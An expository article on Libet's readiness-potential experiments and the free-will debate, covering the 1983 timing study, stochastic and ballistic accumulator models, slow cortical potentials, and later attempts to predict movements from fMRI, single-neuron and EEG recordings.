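# Does the brain decide before the conscious self does? Early neural activity, awareness and levels of agency

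## The question and the experiment that raised it

Free will is the control that people have, or think they have, over their own choices and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) lists two accounts of this control as the most common. On one, an action is up to a person when the person could have chosen otherwise, and on the other, when the person is the source of the action. Philosophers have argued for about two thousand years over whether anyone has such control. Since the 1980s, part of the argument has been about the finding that when people make a simple movement at a moment of their own choosing, brain activity leading up to the movement begins before they report any awareness of deciding to make it. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that the brain decides and the conscious self learns of it afterwards, so free will is an illusion. Others answer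 that the early activity is not a decision, or that it is part of the person's own deciding.

The activity in question is the readiness potential (RP), a slow negative shift in scalp voltage that starts a second or more before a self-initiated movement, meaning one the person times without an outside signal. The neurologist Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke discovered it in Freiburg in 1964. The shift measures only some 10 to 15 microvolts, so the brain's ordinary rhythms obscure it. To detect it, they had people move a hand or foot repeatedly, taped the scalp voltage, and ran the tape backwards from each movement into a computer that averaged the stretches. Activity unrelated to the movement cancelled out and the slow shift remained. One of the early traces in World Neurology's *Experiments Into Readiness for Action* is an average of 512 movements. The RP in these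 studies appears in such averages, and a single movement's recording shows little of it.

The RP begins about a second before a movement, which is a long time to prepare to lift a finger. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, the physiologist Benjamin Libet later explained why this puzzled him. On the traditional view, the conscious will comes first and commands the brain, so the wish to move should appear when the RP begins or earlier. But he thought it unlikely that people wish to move so long before they move. To find out, he had to time a private experience, which at first seemed impossible to him. He eventually had people use a very fast clock to note when they felt the wish to move.

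### The 1983 experiment

For *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) recruited six right-handed college students and got usable data from five. The sixth had poor recordings and hardly any readiness potential (RP). Libet later described the experiment as having nine subjects, but the 1983 figures come from those five. After training, each student attended six to eight half-day sessions, usually one a week.

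The student half reclined in a lounge chair, facing a small round oscilloscope screen about two metres away. A tone signalled the student to relax and look at the centre of the screen. One to three seconds later, a spot of light began to circle near the rim like the second hand of a clock, but it completed each turn in 2.56 seconds. The rim was marked with the usual sixty divisions, so each "second" lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). The student let the spot go round once and then, at any time afterwards, flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand quickly and abruptly. Electrodes on the forearm picked up the first electrical activity in the muscle, and that moment counted as time zero. The researchers averaged the RP over each series of forty trials.

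The experimenters wanted these movements to be as free of outside causes as possible. They told the students to let the urge to act come by itself, without planning when to move. A student who had to blink could do so, but then had to wait for at least one more full turn of the spot before moving, so that the blink would not set the time of the movement.

Within a few seconds of each trial, the student reported where the spot had been at the moment of a particular experience, which depended on the series. In the W series it was the first awareness of wanting to move, and that reported time is still called W. The experimenters also offered the words "urge", "intention" and "decision", though the students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". In the M series the students timed their awareness of actually moving. In the S series they did not move. An experimenter gave the back of the right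 hand a barely noticeable pulse at an irregular moment, and the student reported when he or she felt it. This series served as a check on the method because the experimenters knew the true time of the pulse and could see how far off the reports were.

Students reported in two ways. In some sessions they read a number off the dial. In others the spot stopped somewhere after the movement, and they only judged whether that position was earlier or later on the dial than the one they remembered. Both methods produced W times in the same range. After each series of forty movements, the experimenters also asked whether any had come as a surprise, with no wish to move beforehand. Three of the five students reported a few such movements in some of their series.

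### What the clock and the electrodes showed

Across all 37 W series, W averaged 204 ms before the muscle became active. Averages for single series ranged from 54 ms in one student to 422 ms in another. S averaged 47 ms before the pulse, so students tended to place the pulse slightly earlier than it came. If W reports have the same error, the corrected W is about 150 ms before movement. M averaged 86 ms before the muscle became active, so the students reported moving earlier than they did. Libet and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that M tracks the outgoing command to the muscle and does not depend on sensations coming back from the hand.

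Two investigators judged the onset of the readiness potential (RP) by eye, and a separate rule set it at the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay. The onset varied with planning. In some series, students recalled a vague sense of getting ready to move within the next second or so for at least a few of the forty movements. In others, they said that all forty urges had come without warning. The table gives the averages, using the onsets judged by eye.

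| Series | Number of series | RP onset before movement | W before movement | RP onset before W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some preplanning (type I) | 12 | 1,025 ms | 233 ms | about 800 ms |
| No preplanning (type II) | 20 | 535 ms | 192 ms | about 350 ms |
| No preplanning, late onset (type III) | 5 | 270 ms | 183 ms | about 90 ms |

The type II row became famous, usually with the onset rounded to 550 ms. These movements looked the most spontaneous, and the RP still began about a third of a second before the reported wish to move. The small gap in the last row depends on how one picks the onset. The area rule widens it to about 330 ms, much the same as in type II, and shrinks the type I gap to about 500 ms.

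In all 37 series, the averaged RP began before the average W. The experimenters could measure the RP only as an average, so they could not match each wish to the brain activity before that particular movement. Instead, they compared individual W reports with the averaged RP onset. In 26 of the 36 series they checked this way, none of the forty reports came before that onset.

### What Libet and colleagues concluded

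They concluded that the brain "evidently 'decides' to initiate" the act, or at least to prepare for it, before the person can report being aware of any decision. The quotation marks around "decides" and the weaker alternative about preparing are both theirs. By "unconscious" they meant only that a process does not appear in conscious experience.

Libet and colleagues wrote that their evidence concerned one very limited kind of act, and they did not conclude that free will is an illusion. They thought the finding could be extended to other spontaneous acts that people perform without deliberating, but said it did not rule out conscious initiation when a person deliberates first. They also held that a person can consciously veto a movement after the readiness potential has begun. Libet kept this view of the veto in his later writing, arguing that free will could not start a voluntary act but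 could control whether it went ahead.

A proximal intention is an intention to do something now, and a distal intention is an intention to do something later. In *Free Will and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), the philosopher Alfred Mele gives the examples of deciding to answer a knock at the door now and deciding to write a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow. Mele points out that Libet studied proximal intentions. Libet's students had also formed a distal intention, to come to the laboratory and flex a wrist forty times when asked, but no one timed it. Mele adds that an intention need not come from a decision. A person who arrives at work and unlocks the office door as usual intends to unlock it, but has nothing to decide because they were never unsure what to do. The 1983 instructions, however, used "urge", "intention" and "decision" as names for one experience.

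### The argument against free will in six steps

Other writers drew the stronger conclusion. In 2002 the social psychologist Daniel Wegner used Libet's findings, among many others, to argue that the experience of conscious willing is an illusion. Getting from the 1983 experiment to the claim that people lack free will requires an argument something like the following.

1. The onset of the RP marks the moment at which the brain decides to move.
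2. W marks the moment at which the person becomes aware of that decision.
3. An intention that comes after the decision does not cause the act.
4. What the brain has decided, the person has not decided.
5. What holds for the flick of a wrist holds for choices in general.
6. Free will requires that people consciously initiate what they do.

If all six are true, people do not have free will. Shorter versions are common. *What Are the Implications of the Free Will Debate*, from Big Questions Online, gives one with three propositions: participants in the experiments decide unconsciously, only conscious decisions can be free, and people always decide the way the participants did. In another paper, Mele sets out a similar three-premise argument that probably no overt actions are free. He had disputed the first premise in work from 2009, and in this paper he attacks only the second. The six-step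 version divides the same reasoning into more steps, which makes more of the points of disagreement visible. A person can accept or reject each step independently.

Someone can accept every number in the table above and still deny that the RP's onset marks a decision. The activity could be preparation for a movement that may or may not follow, with the decision itself coming later, perhaps close to W. Libet and colleagues considered one such model, in which noisy activity has to reach a threshold, and replied that something must still start the activity. The claim about W is separate and relies on people's ability to time a wish against a moving spot. If they do this badly, nobody knows when awareness began, whether or not the brain had already decided.

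Step 3 is the claim that the conscious intention plays no part in causing the movement. This would not follow even if the brain decided half a second ahead and awareness came later, because a process already under way might need the intention in order to end in a movement. Libet considered this possibility and thought it unlikely, since people carry out fairly automatic voluntary acts with no reportable wish to do so.

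In step 4, the brain and the person become two parties, one of which decided first. Whether they are two depends on what philosophers call levels of description. A level of description is a vocabulary and a set of states for describing a system. For example, one can describe the same student as neurons firing or as a person intending to flex a wrist. Lower-level states realise the higher-level state they make up. Many different patterns of firing can realise the same intention, just as ink, chalk or pixels can realise the same word. Someone who thinks that the early brain activity partly realises the person's own deciding can agree that the brain decided before W but deny that the person had not yet decided.

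Step 5 applies the laboratory result to decisions in everyday life. Choosing when to flick a wrist is an arbitrary choice, because the person has no reason to prefer one moment to another. When people take a job or end a marriage, they make a deliberate choice, with reasons and outcomes that matter. Libet and colleagues saw the flick's lack of larger meaning as an advantage, because it seemed to rule out outside influences. A critic can accept all their conclusions about wrist flicks but deny that these extend to deliberate choices.

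That leaves the claim that free will requires conscious initiation, which no electrode can test. Libet himself held a close relative of it. The psychologist Max Velmans had suggested that a choice with an unconscious beginning could still be the individual's own genuine choice, and a free one. Libet found this unacceptable. We do not hold people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure, he argued, because they have no conscious control over it, and he saw no reason to treat an act that develops unconsciously in a healthy person any differently. So Libet could have given up step 4 entirely and still have thought that an unconscious choice is not free. (His own version asks for conscious control, which a veto would supply. Step 6 asks for conscious initiation, and is stronger.)

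### Determinism and the standard positions

Most of the older debate concerns a different threat, determinism, which is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this from predictability, since a deterministic world can be too complicated for any creature in it to forecast. It also distinguishes determinism from fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does.

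Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes, an early defender, defined freedom as the absence of external obstacles, so a person who does what he wants unobstructed acts freely, whatever caused him to want it. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political view of the same name, holds that free will and determinism cannot both be true and that people do have free will, which implies that determinism is false. Libertarians usually reason that the distant past and the laws of nature are not up to us, so if these fix our actions, our actions are not up to us either. Free will scepticism is the view that people do not have free will. PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism* describes sceptics as a minority among philosophers, and most of them argue from determinism or chance. Only a very few argue from the claim that conscious thought plays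 no part in causing actions, and the argument from the RP is of this kind.

Compatibilists and libertarians can each take either side on whether a free choice has to begin consciously. Libet also separated this question from whether voluntary acts obey deterministic laws, which he considered the deeper question and which his experiments left open. None of the argument's six steps involves determinism. The argument would be the same if pure chance in the brain started the activity half a second before each movement and the wish to move appeared 350 ms later.

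## How brain activity builds up before a spontaneous movement

The argument against free will starts from the claim that the brain decides to move at the onset of the readiness potential (RP). Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, call this the early-decision account. On this account, the brain decides unconsciously at about the point where the averaged trace leaves its baseline, then plans and prepares the movement during the rest of the rise. Late-decision accounts place the decision in roughly the last 200 ms before the movement. On these accounts, the early part of the RP precedes the decision, so its onset does not show that the brain has decided to move.

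The early-decision account is the natural reading of the averaged recordings, but it leaves some things unexplained. The readiness potential (RP), a signal over the motor areas, grows until the hand moves. This looks like preparation, and preparing a movement seems to require having already decided to make it. But the account doesn't explain why the brain would then take a second or more to press a button, or why the delay varies so much. It also doesn't explain why computer systems that try to detect an upcoming movement from the RP in real time have done only modestly better than chance. A similar slow negative shift also appears when people sit still and wait for important information, such as feedback on a task.

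Averaging many recordings might remove the noise from a signal that is present before every movement, or it might produce a shape that no single recording has. Looking at single recordings doesn't settle which, because the readiness potential (RP) is too faint to pick out in them.

### The stochastic accumulator

Psychologists have long used accumulator models to describe decisions about what people perceive. Someone who thinks they hear a phone in another room gathers noisy evidence from moment to moment, and gets up once the total reaches a threshold. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the brain uses the same machinery in Libet's task, where the instructions rule out any evidence about when to move. In place of evidence, the accumulator receives a weak, steady push and random noise.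 This is the stochastic accumulator. In each small step of time its level changes by

dx = (I − kx)dt + cξ√dt

- x is the current level of activity, which starts each trial at zero.
- I is the steady push, or "imperative". Participants know that they are supposed to move at some point fairly soon.
- k is the leak. The higher the level, the faster it drains away.
- ξ is a fresh random number at each step, from a bell curve centred on zero, and c sets the size of the noise.
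- dt is the length of the step, one millisecond in the simulations. The noise goes with √dt because independent random steps partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of time.

The movement follows when x first reaches a fixed threshold.

Schurger and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced how long their participants waited before moving: I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298, with c fixed at 0.1. Without noise, the level x climbs until the leak cancels the push, when kx = I. It gets about 90 per cent of the way there in five seconds and levels off at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, which is below the threshold, so no movement ever occurs. With noise, the level fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 higher, about four-fifths of a standard deviation, so an ordinary fluctuation will reach it before long. If I were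 zero, the level would fluctuate around zero, three standard deviations below the threshold, and noise alone would rarely raise it that far.

### How averaging produces a ramp

The simulated RP is the average of many such wandering traces, lined up at the moment each one crossed the threshold. At that moment every trace is at the threshold, by construction. The noise shifts the level by only about 0.003 in a typical millisecond, so one millisecond earlier every trace was just below it. A tenth of a second earlier the traces were still fairly close to the threshold, though more spread out. Several seconds earlier they had little in common, and their ups and downs cancel in the average. The result is a curve that is nearly flat at first and climbs smoothly towards the crossing. (The real RP goes downwards, so the researchers flip the sign.)

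Individual traces need not look like this. One may have climbed for two seconds, while another reached 0.28, fell back to 0.1 and then rose sharply. The curve also has no starting point, because it gets gradually smaller further back in time. Wherever a researcher marks the onset, nothing in particular happened at that time in the individual trials.

The bias comes from looking only at recordings that end in a movement. Suppose someone painted a line on a harbour wall and averaged the water level over the ten seconds before each wave that reached it. The average would rise smoothly to the line, because swells that stopped just short were left out. Jeay-Bizot later added the missing comparison, recordings that do not end in a movement, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*.

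Libet and colleagues had objected to an earlier threshold model, arguing that something must still start the activity. On the accumulator account, no separate trigger is needed, because the activity fluctuates all the time and a movement occurs when a fluctuation happens to go high enough. This might also explain why crayfish show much the same build-up, lasting one to two seconds, before movements they initiate themselves. The build-up requires only slow random fluctuations in the nervous system, which seem to be common among animals.

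### The 2012 experiments

To test the model, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with sixteen people, who pressed a button with the thumb while watching a clock that took three seconds per turn. Fourteen of them showed an RP. The researchers fitted the model to the waiting times alone, then used the same parameters to simulate the RP. From three seconds to 150 ms before the press, the simulated curve closely matched the recorded one (r² = 0.96), and nearby parameter values gave a worse match.

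They also ran 150 trials per person in which a click could sound at an unpredictable moment, and the participant then had to press the button as fast as possible. If the motor system is always drifting toward and away from its threshold, people should respond fastest to clicks that come when it is near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third.

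Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they had no way to predict it. The researchers asked them to say "coincidence" if they had been about to press anyway when it came, and left out those trials (about 4 per cent). Fast responses came no later in the trial than slow ones, which rules out a general readiness that grows as the trial goes on. Schurger and colleagues concluded only that the RP could reflect spontaneous activity, and wrote that further research would have to confirm that it does.

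### The input or the output

If the brain contains an accumulator, a scalp electrode might pick up the accumulated level or the noise that feeds into it. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, re-examined the 2012 recordings to find out which. In the original model, each random number was independent of the last, but the new version used noise that drifts slowly, as brain activity does.

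The two possibilities predict opposite results. A short wait usually means that the input was strong and the level climbed steeply, so well before the crossing the input was already high but the level was still low. When the wait was long, the input was weaker and the level had been fairly high for some time. In the recordings, the early RP was larger when the wait was short, which fits the input rather than the level. The close match found in 2012 between the accumulated level and the average RP is therefore less convincing than it looked, because the level seems to have been the wrong thing to compare with the RP.

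Schurger also added a second, slightly lower threshold to the model. Crossing it gives an advance warning that contributes to W, the reported time of the urge. A slow climb takes longer to get from the lower threshold to the upper one, so W should come earlier after long waits. It did in thirteen of the fourteen participants, though the correlation across all trials was only −0.12.

### Slow cortical potentials

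Researchers in Germany arrived at a similar view without an accumulator. The voltage over the cortex constantly drifts up and down, and these drifts are called slow cortical potentials. In *'Catching the waves'*, Schmidt, Jo and colleagues (2016) proposed that people are more likely to start a voluntary movement during a negative drift, because cortical neurons fire more readily then. Averaging over movements therefore includes more negative drifts than positive ones, which produces the RP. They call this explanation the selective slow cortical potential sampling hypothesis.

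Much of the support comes from Jo, Hinterberger and colleagues, in *Spontaneous EEG fluctuations determine the readiness potential*. Thirteen people did Libet's task, and eleven of them also did a version in which they only timed a tone and made no spontaneous movement. For each trial, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 2.5 seconds of voltage before the press or the tone. The slope was positive before tones in 50 per cent of trials, as expected if the drift is random. It was positive before presses in 33 per cent, so about a third of the movements followed a drift in the opposite direction to the readiness potential.

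This does not quite show that the early RP is a by-product of averaging, because a small real ramp, hidden under larger noise in every trial, would skew the count in the same way. But a hidden ramp should also make the negative drifts steeper than the positive ones, and Jo and colleagues found no such difference until about 500 ms before the press. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest one. In the last 500 ms, trials that had been drifting in the positive direction turned sharply negative, so the late part of the RP seems related to making the movement.

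Schmidt and colleagues also link the slow drifts to the urge to act. An idw (German science news service) press release on their work describes an experienced meditator whose RP was stronger when he followed an inner impulse to move and weaker when he moved without one. This is only one case, and someone who has learned to watch for such impulses may not be typical.

### A model with no noise along the way

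Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that the stochastic accumulator is supposed to add up. Researchers infer them from averages, and a model without them fits the same averages.

Their example is the linear ballistic accumulator, which psychologists first devised for perceptual decisions. At the start of each trial, the simulation randomly draws a starting level and a rate of climb, and the level then rises in a straight line. In Bogler and colleagues' version, the threshold is 6,000 and the starting level is between 0 and 4,000. A trial that starts at 2,000 and climbs by 1 per step crosses the threshold after 4,000 steps, while one that starts at 3,000 and climbs by 2 per step crosses it after 1,500.

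Averaging these straight lines backwards from the crossing also produces a curve like the RP. Close to the crossing, the average includes both steep and shallow lines. Further back, many of the steep lines have not begun, so mostly shallow ones remain and the curve flattens. The model's waiting times have a long tail, as real ones do. A click that comes when the line is already near the threshold also gets a faster response. The main experimental result of 2012 therefore fits both models.

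Schurger's comparison of short and long waits looks like a better test. In a linear ballistic accumulator, short waits tend to go with steep lines, so the early level should be lower before short waits, but the recorded RP was larger. Supposing that the electrodes pick up the input doesn't explain this, because the input in this model is constant within a trial and would produce no ramp. This counts against the simple version of the model, though a more complicated version could probably fit the result.

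Bogler and colleagues also think that descriptions of the stochastic accumulator overstate the role of noise. In any one millisecond, the noise is about 0.003 and the push only about 0.0001. But the push always goes the same way, so it adds up to 0.11 after one second and 0.99 after nine. The noise can go in either direction, so its typical total grows only with the square root of time, from 0.1 after one second to 0.3 after nine. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the push had contributed 0.7 on average by the time of the crossing, and the noise had contributed an average of zero.

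That zero is easy to misread, because noise with a mean of zero tends to average out to nothing at the crossing, however much it affects the timing. The push is identical in every trial, so all the variation in when the simulated movements come is due to the noise, as Bogler and colleagues agree. But they are right that the push does more than lift the level to a plateau and leave the rest to chance. In 52.7 per cent of their simulated trials, the crossing came within five seconds, while the average level was still climbing. With Schurger's 2018 values (I = 0.1, k = 0.6, threshold 0.1256), the push would take the level to 0.167 without any noise, crossing the threshold after about 2.3 seconds, so the noise only makes the movement earlier or later.

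Recordings from inside the brain might show which model is right, but the two sides interpret the same rat study differently. In the study, rats waiting for a large reward sometimes spontaneously gave up and took a small one. In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues cite activity that ramped up in the rats' motor cortex before they gave up, a pattern that a stochastic accumulator can reproduce. Bogler and colleagues reply that the neurons whose activity predicted the waiting time mostly did so around the start of the trial, or even before it. If the timing depended on noise that continued throughout the wait, the predictive activity should have appeared later.

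Other findings suggest that the buildup is more than noise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people who were waiting for a target skip ahead whenever they chose, and in other blocks told them when to skip. Brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before the skips people timed themselves. A stochastic accumulator can reproduce this if one also assumes that the noise shrinks before the movement. Schurger and colleagues argued in 2021 that shrinking noise is no better a sign of intentional preparation than the RP itself. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, link the RP to the outcome people expect from pressing a button. Fluctuations alone give no reason to expect this link, although such a prediction could occur alongside them.

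### What counts as the decision

The accounts disagree about which event deserves the name "decision", as well as about when it happens.

| Account | What the early RP is | What counts as the decision | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early decision | Preparation for a movement the brain has already chosen | The unconscious event at RP onset | From about half a second to more than a second before the movement |
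| Stochastic accumulator | An average of fluctuations that led to a crossing | The threshold crossing | About 150 ms before the button press |
| Slow cortical potential sampling | An average of slow drifts, most of them negative | Going along with an urge to move | After the urge, with no exact time |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | An average of straight climbs | The crossing, or the setting of the climb | Just before the movement, or at the start of the trial |

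For Schurger and colleagues, the crossing is the brain's commitment to move now, and the movement will follow unless something actively stops it. They compare it to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, when someone could still stop the fall by quickly removing one further along. Some of their evidence for the timing does not depend on the model. The pathway from the motor cortex to the muscles becomes abruptly more excitable about 100 ms before the muscle contracts, which in their set-up was about 150 ms before the button press. Their participants' average W was 152 ms before the press. If this is right, W should not be compared with the RP's onset, and Libet's gap disappears because people reported the decision at about the time the brain made it.

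The linear ballistic accumulator is harder to classify. Bogler and colleagues call it an early-decision model because its starting values fix when the activity crosses the threshold. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), who test such models in *Probing for intentions* by interrupting people with probes, point out that the start of the ramp marks no special event in either kind of accumulator. It also seems hasty to treat whatever fixes a movement as a decision to make it. In a deterministic world, conditions before a person's birth fix all their movements, but nobody thinks the decisions were made then. Setting the starting values would be an early decision only if it were something like the brain settling on a time to move. The model leaves this open, since the values could equally reflect how impatient the person happens to be on that trial.

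Bogler and colleagues raise a related doubt about the stochastic accumulator model. Its noise may be random only in the sense that researchers cannot predict it. If so, earlier events might have determined the threshold crossing in this model too.

Even if the late-decision accounts are right, and the brain commits to moving at about the moment when people say they decided, noise still determines why it commits then and not half a second later. It is hard to see why a random fluctuation should be any more the person's own than an unconscious decision. It could even be less so, since an unconscious decision might at least reflect what the person wants.

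Schurger and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2021. They answered that a person with no reason to prefer one moment can leave the timing to a process that is not really theirs, and that bringing the system close to its threshold may itself count as something the person does. *The performance of mind* (2026) goes further and treats the whole buildup as guided by a conscious intention that participants formed before the RP began. In a similar everyday example from the 2012 paper, someone reading the newspaper puts a cup of coffee within reach, meaning to drink it, and eventually reaches for it without having picked the moment. Few people would deny that the reader is the one reaching. It is less clear whether the timing is also the reader's doing if only noise settled it, and a model that fit the RP better would not answer that question.

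## How much early brain activity predicts, and for which choices

Very different models of the readiness potential (RP) produce the same averaged curve, so the curve cannot show when the brain commits to a movement. Prediction is a more direct test. If the brain has already decided a second before a button press, a good enough measurement of its activity at that point should reveal that a press is coming. If the early activity is a drift that often ends without a movement, even a perfect measurement would give many false alarms.

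Researchers can try to predict whether a person is about to move, when the movement will come, or which movement it will be, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, someone who knows that a friend nearly always orders tea can predict the order, but may not know whether the friend will turn up today. In the experiments that follow, the predictions come from classifiers, computer programs that learn from labelled recordings how to sort new ones.

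### Left or right, up to ten seconds ahead

The best-known attempt to predict which movement a person will make is a 2008 study by Soon, Brass and colleagues, *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. Participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose one of two buttons and pressed it at once with the left or right index finger. Afterwards they reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They waited 21.6 seconds on average before pressing, so the researchers could examine a long period of earlier brain activity. By these reports, participants made 88.6 per cent of their decisions in the last second before the press.

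For each small region of the brain and each point in time, the researchers trained a classifier to tell left presses from right ones. During the press, it succeeded in the motor areas, as they expected. Before the decision, it succeeded in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in a region of the parietal cortex further back. Information about the choice was present seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by a few seconds, Soon and colleagues estimated that the neural activity came up to ten seconds before the decision. The fine pattern of activity within each region differed slightly between left and right, though neither region became more active overall during the wait.

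They could also predict when the decision would come, starting about five seconds beforehand, mainly from activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps to prepare movements, and the neighbouring pre-SMA. The early information about side and timing therefore came from different parts of the brain.

These results answered two complaints about Libet's experiment. A lead of several seconds is too long to be explained by people misjudging when they decided. Libet's participants also had only one movement to make, so the RP could have been general preparation, but the patterns in the scanner were specific to one button or the other.

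In Soon and colleagues' graphs, predictions from the early regions were right only about 50 to 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, although they write of "high accuracy".

### What 60 per cent amounts to

Information theory gives a way to say how much of a choice such a prediction settles. If left and right are equally likely, it takes one bit of information to fix the choice. After hearing a prediction that is right with probability p, a listener's remaining uncertainty in bits is

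H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, the remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits. The prediction therefore removes 1 − 0.971, or about 0.03, of the original one bit of uncertainty.

| Accuracy on a two-way choice | Information supplied, in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

This assumes that the classifier is equally reliable for left and right. It also measures only the information in the classifier's guess. The brain activity itself may contain more, because a scanner blurs together huge numbers of neurons. Even during the press, when participants had certainly made up their minds, the graphs for the motor areas show accuracy no higher than 75 per cent, which is 0.19 of a bit. If the method misses that much information about a choice already made, an earlier score of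 0.03 does not prove that the choice was still unsettled.

The published average accuracy of 60 per cent could also arise in very different ways. The brain might lean slightly towards one button in every trial, or it might have fully decided in one trial out of five and not at all in the other four (0.2 × 100 per cent + 0.8 × 50 per cent = 60 per cent). The second possibility would fit the claim that the brain decides first, at least some of the time.

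A slight bias toward one button would not be surprising, because people with no reason to prefer either must break the tie, and small differences already present in the brain could help them do so. Habit is one possible source of bias, since the last press partly predicts the next in anyone who tends to alternate. Soon and colleagues checked that the activity patterns did not carry over from the previous trial, and found that runs of presses on the same side were about as long as random choices would produce.

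They also suggested that the frontopolar cortex may be where the brain first makes the decision, and that the parietal region stores it until the person becomes aware of it. Their evidence came from an extra experiment in which a signal told participants when to choose and they pressed later. Frontopolar patterns predicted the side while people were choosing, and parietal patterns predicted it during the delay. But people chose consciously in that experiment. The frontopolar cortex may therefore take part in choosing, but this does not show that it had finished an unconscious choice ten seconds ahead in the main experiment. Participants in the main experiment reported only when they decided, so they might have thought vaguely about one button for a while before settling on it.

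In *Unconscious decisions in the brain*, the senior researcher, John-Dylan Haynes, told the Max Planck Society that the findings cast doubt on the assumption that the conscious mind makes our decisions. In a more careful press release on idw, the researchers said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a decision prepared in these areas could still be reversed.

### Recordings from single neurons

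A much higher figure comes from Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*. They recorded from twelve epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began, and had chosen the locations for medical reasons. The recordings covered 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons that the electrode could not separate, and 760 of these were in the medial frontal lobe, which includes the SMA. The patients did Libet's task on a laptop, and W, the reported time of the urge, averaged 193 ms before the key press.

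Of the 760 frontal units, 128 (17 per cent) fired at a different rate in the last 400 ms before W than between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before it. In the temporal lobe, 8 per cent of units did. Of the 128 frontal units, 73 slowed down and 55 sped up. One unit alone predicted little. In one session, predictions half a second before W were almost 60 per cent accurate using the best unit and 73 per cent accurate using all 37 units. To improve accuracy, the researchers pooled units from different patients and sessions as if they belonged to one brain. With 256 pooled units from the SMA, the classifier was more than 80 per cent accurate at 700 ms before W.

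This 80 per cent is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent from a scanner, because the classifier had a different task. It had to distinguish activity shortly before W from activity about two seconds earlier in the same trials, all of which led up to an urge and a key press. Its score means that the neurons had usually changed their firing by shortly before W. Nobody counted how often the same change occurs without an urge following, so the score cannot be used to estimate how often someone watching the neurons would be right in predicting an urge.

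The same applies to their prediction of timing. A program that searched each trial for W found one in 98 per cent of trials, on average 152 ms before the reported time, with a standard deviation of 370 ms. That is fairly precise, but every trial contained a W. In three patients who also chose which hand to use, a classifier identified the hand from neural activity well above chance, although the sample was only 83 units.

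Fried and colleagues suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined firing of neurons crosses a threshold. Like the accumulator model, this proposal is compatible with a late decision.

### Trials that end without a movement

In a 2026 eLife preprint, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues made the missing comparison with recordings that do not end in a movement. They recorded EEG from fifteen participants watching a slideshow of nature photographs, with 350 to 1,400 trials each. Before each photograph, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared. On manual trials, participants looked at the picture for at least about three seconds, without counting, and then pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. On automatic trials, they waited for the picture to change.

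The computer drew the automatic delays at random from each participant's own waiting times, so both kinds of trial lasted about equally long. Both also ended with the same event on the screen, and the main difference was that only one kind ended with a press.

The averaged EEG showed the usual slow shift before the presses. Its estimated onset was 1.13 seconds before the press when judged by eye, 0.77 seconds by the area rule Libet's group also used, and 0.53 seconds by a statistical test. A weaker build-up also preceded the automatic changes, probably because people were expecting the next picture.

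The classifier received half a second of EEG at a time and predicted whether it came from a manual or an automatic trial. It combined 200 simple rules, each of which checked whether one feature of the signal was above or below a threshold. Training for each new rule gave more weight to the examples that the previous rules had got wrong. The researchers trained and tested the classifier every 20 ms along the recording, always testing on trials not used in training. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that, given one manual and one automatic trial, it rates the manual one as more likely to be manual. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

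The AUC stayed near 0.5 until about 100 ms before the press, then rose sharply to 0.87 just after it. For individual participants, the median time at which it rose reliably above 0.5 was 20 ms after the press. By a different measure, based on single trials, correct classification began at a median of 85 ms before the press. By both measures, most of the slow shift had passed before the classifier could detect an upcoming press. This fits the late-decision accounts and the finding that people can still cancel a movement until about 200 ms before it.

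The researchers then analysed the same recordings in the usual way, comparing each stretch before a press with the stretch from 3 to 2.5 seconds before the press in the same trial. With this method, classification succeeded about one second earlier by the single-trial measure and almost two seconds earlier by the AUC.

This early success does not require a decision. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reproduced it with two sets of simulated signals, one from the accumulator model and the other of pink noise, a random signal in which slow drifts are larger than fast ones. When they randomly divided each set into "manual" and "automatic" trials, the classifier could not tell the two apart. When they compared later stretches with earlier ones, it did well long before the end. In a slowly drifting signal, moments close together are more alike than moments far apart, so a classifier can tell later stretches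 from earlier ones without learning anything about movement.

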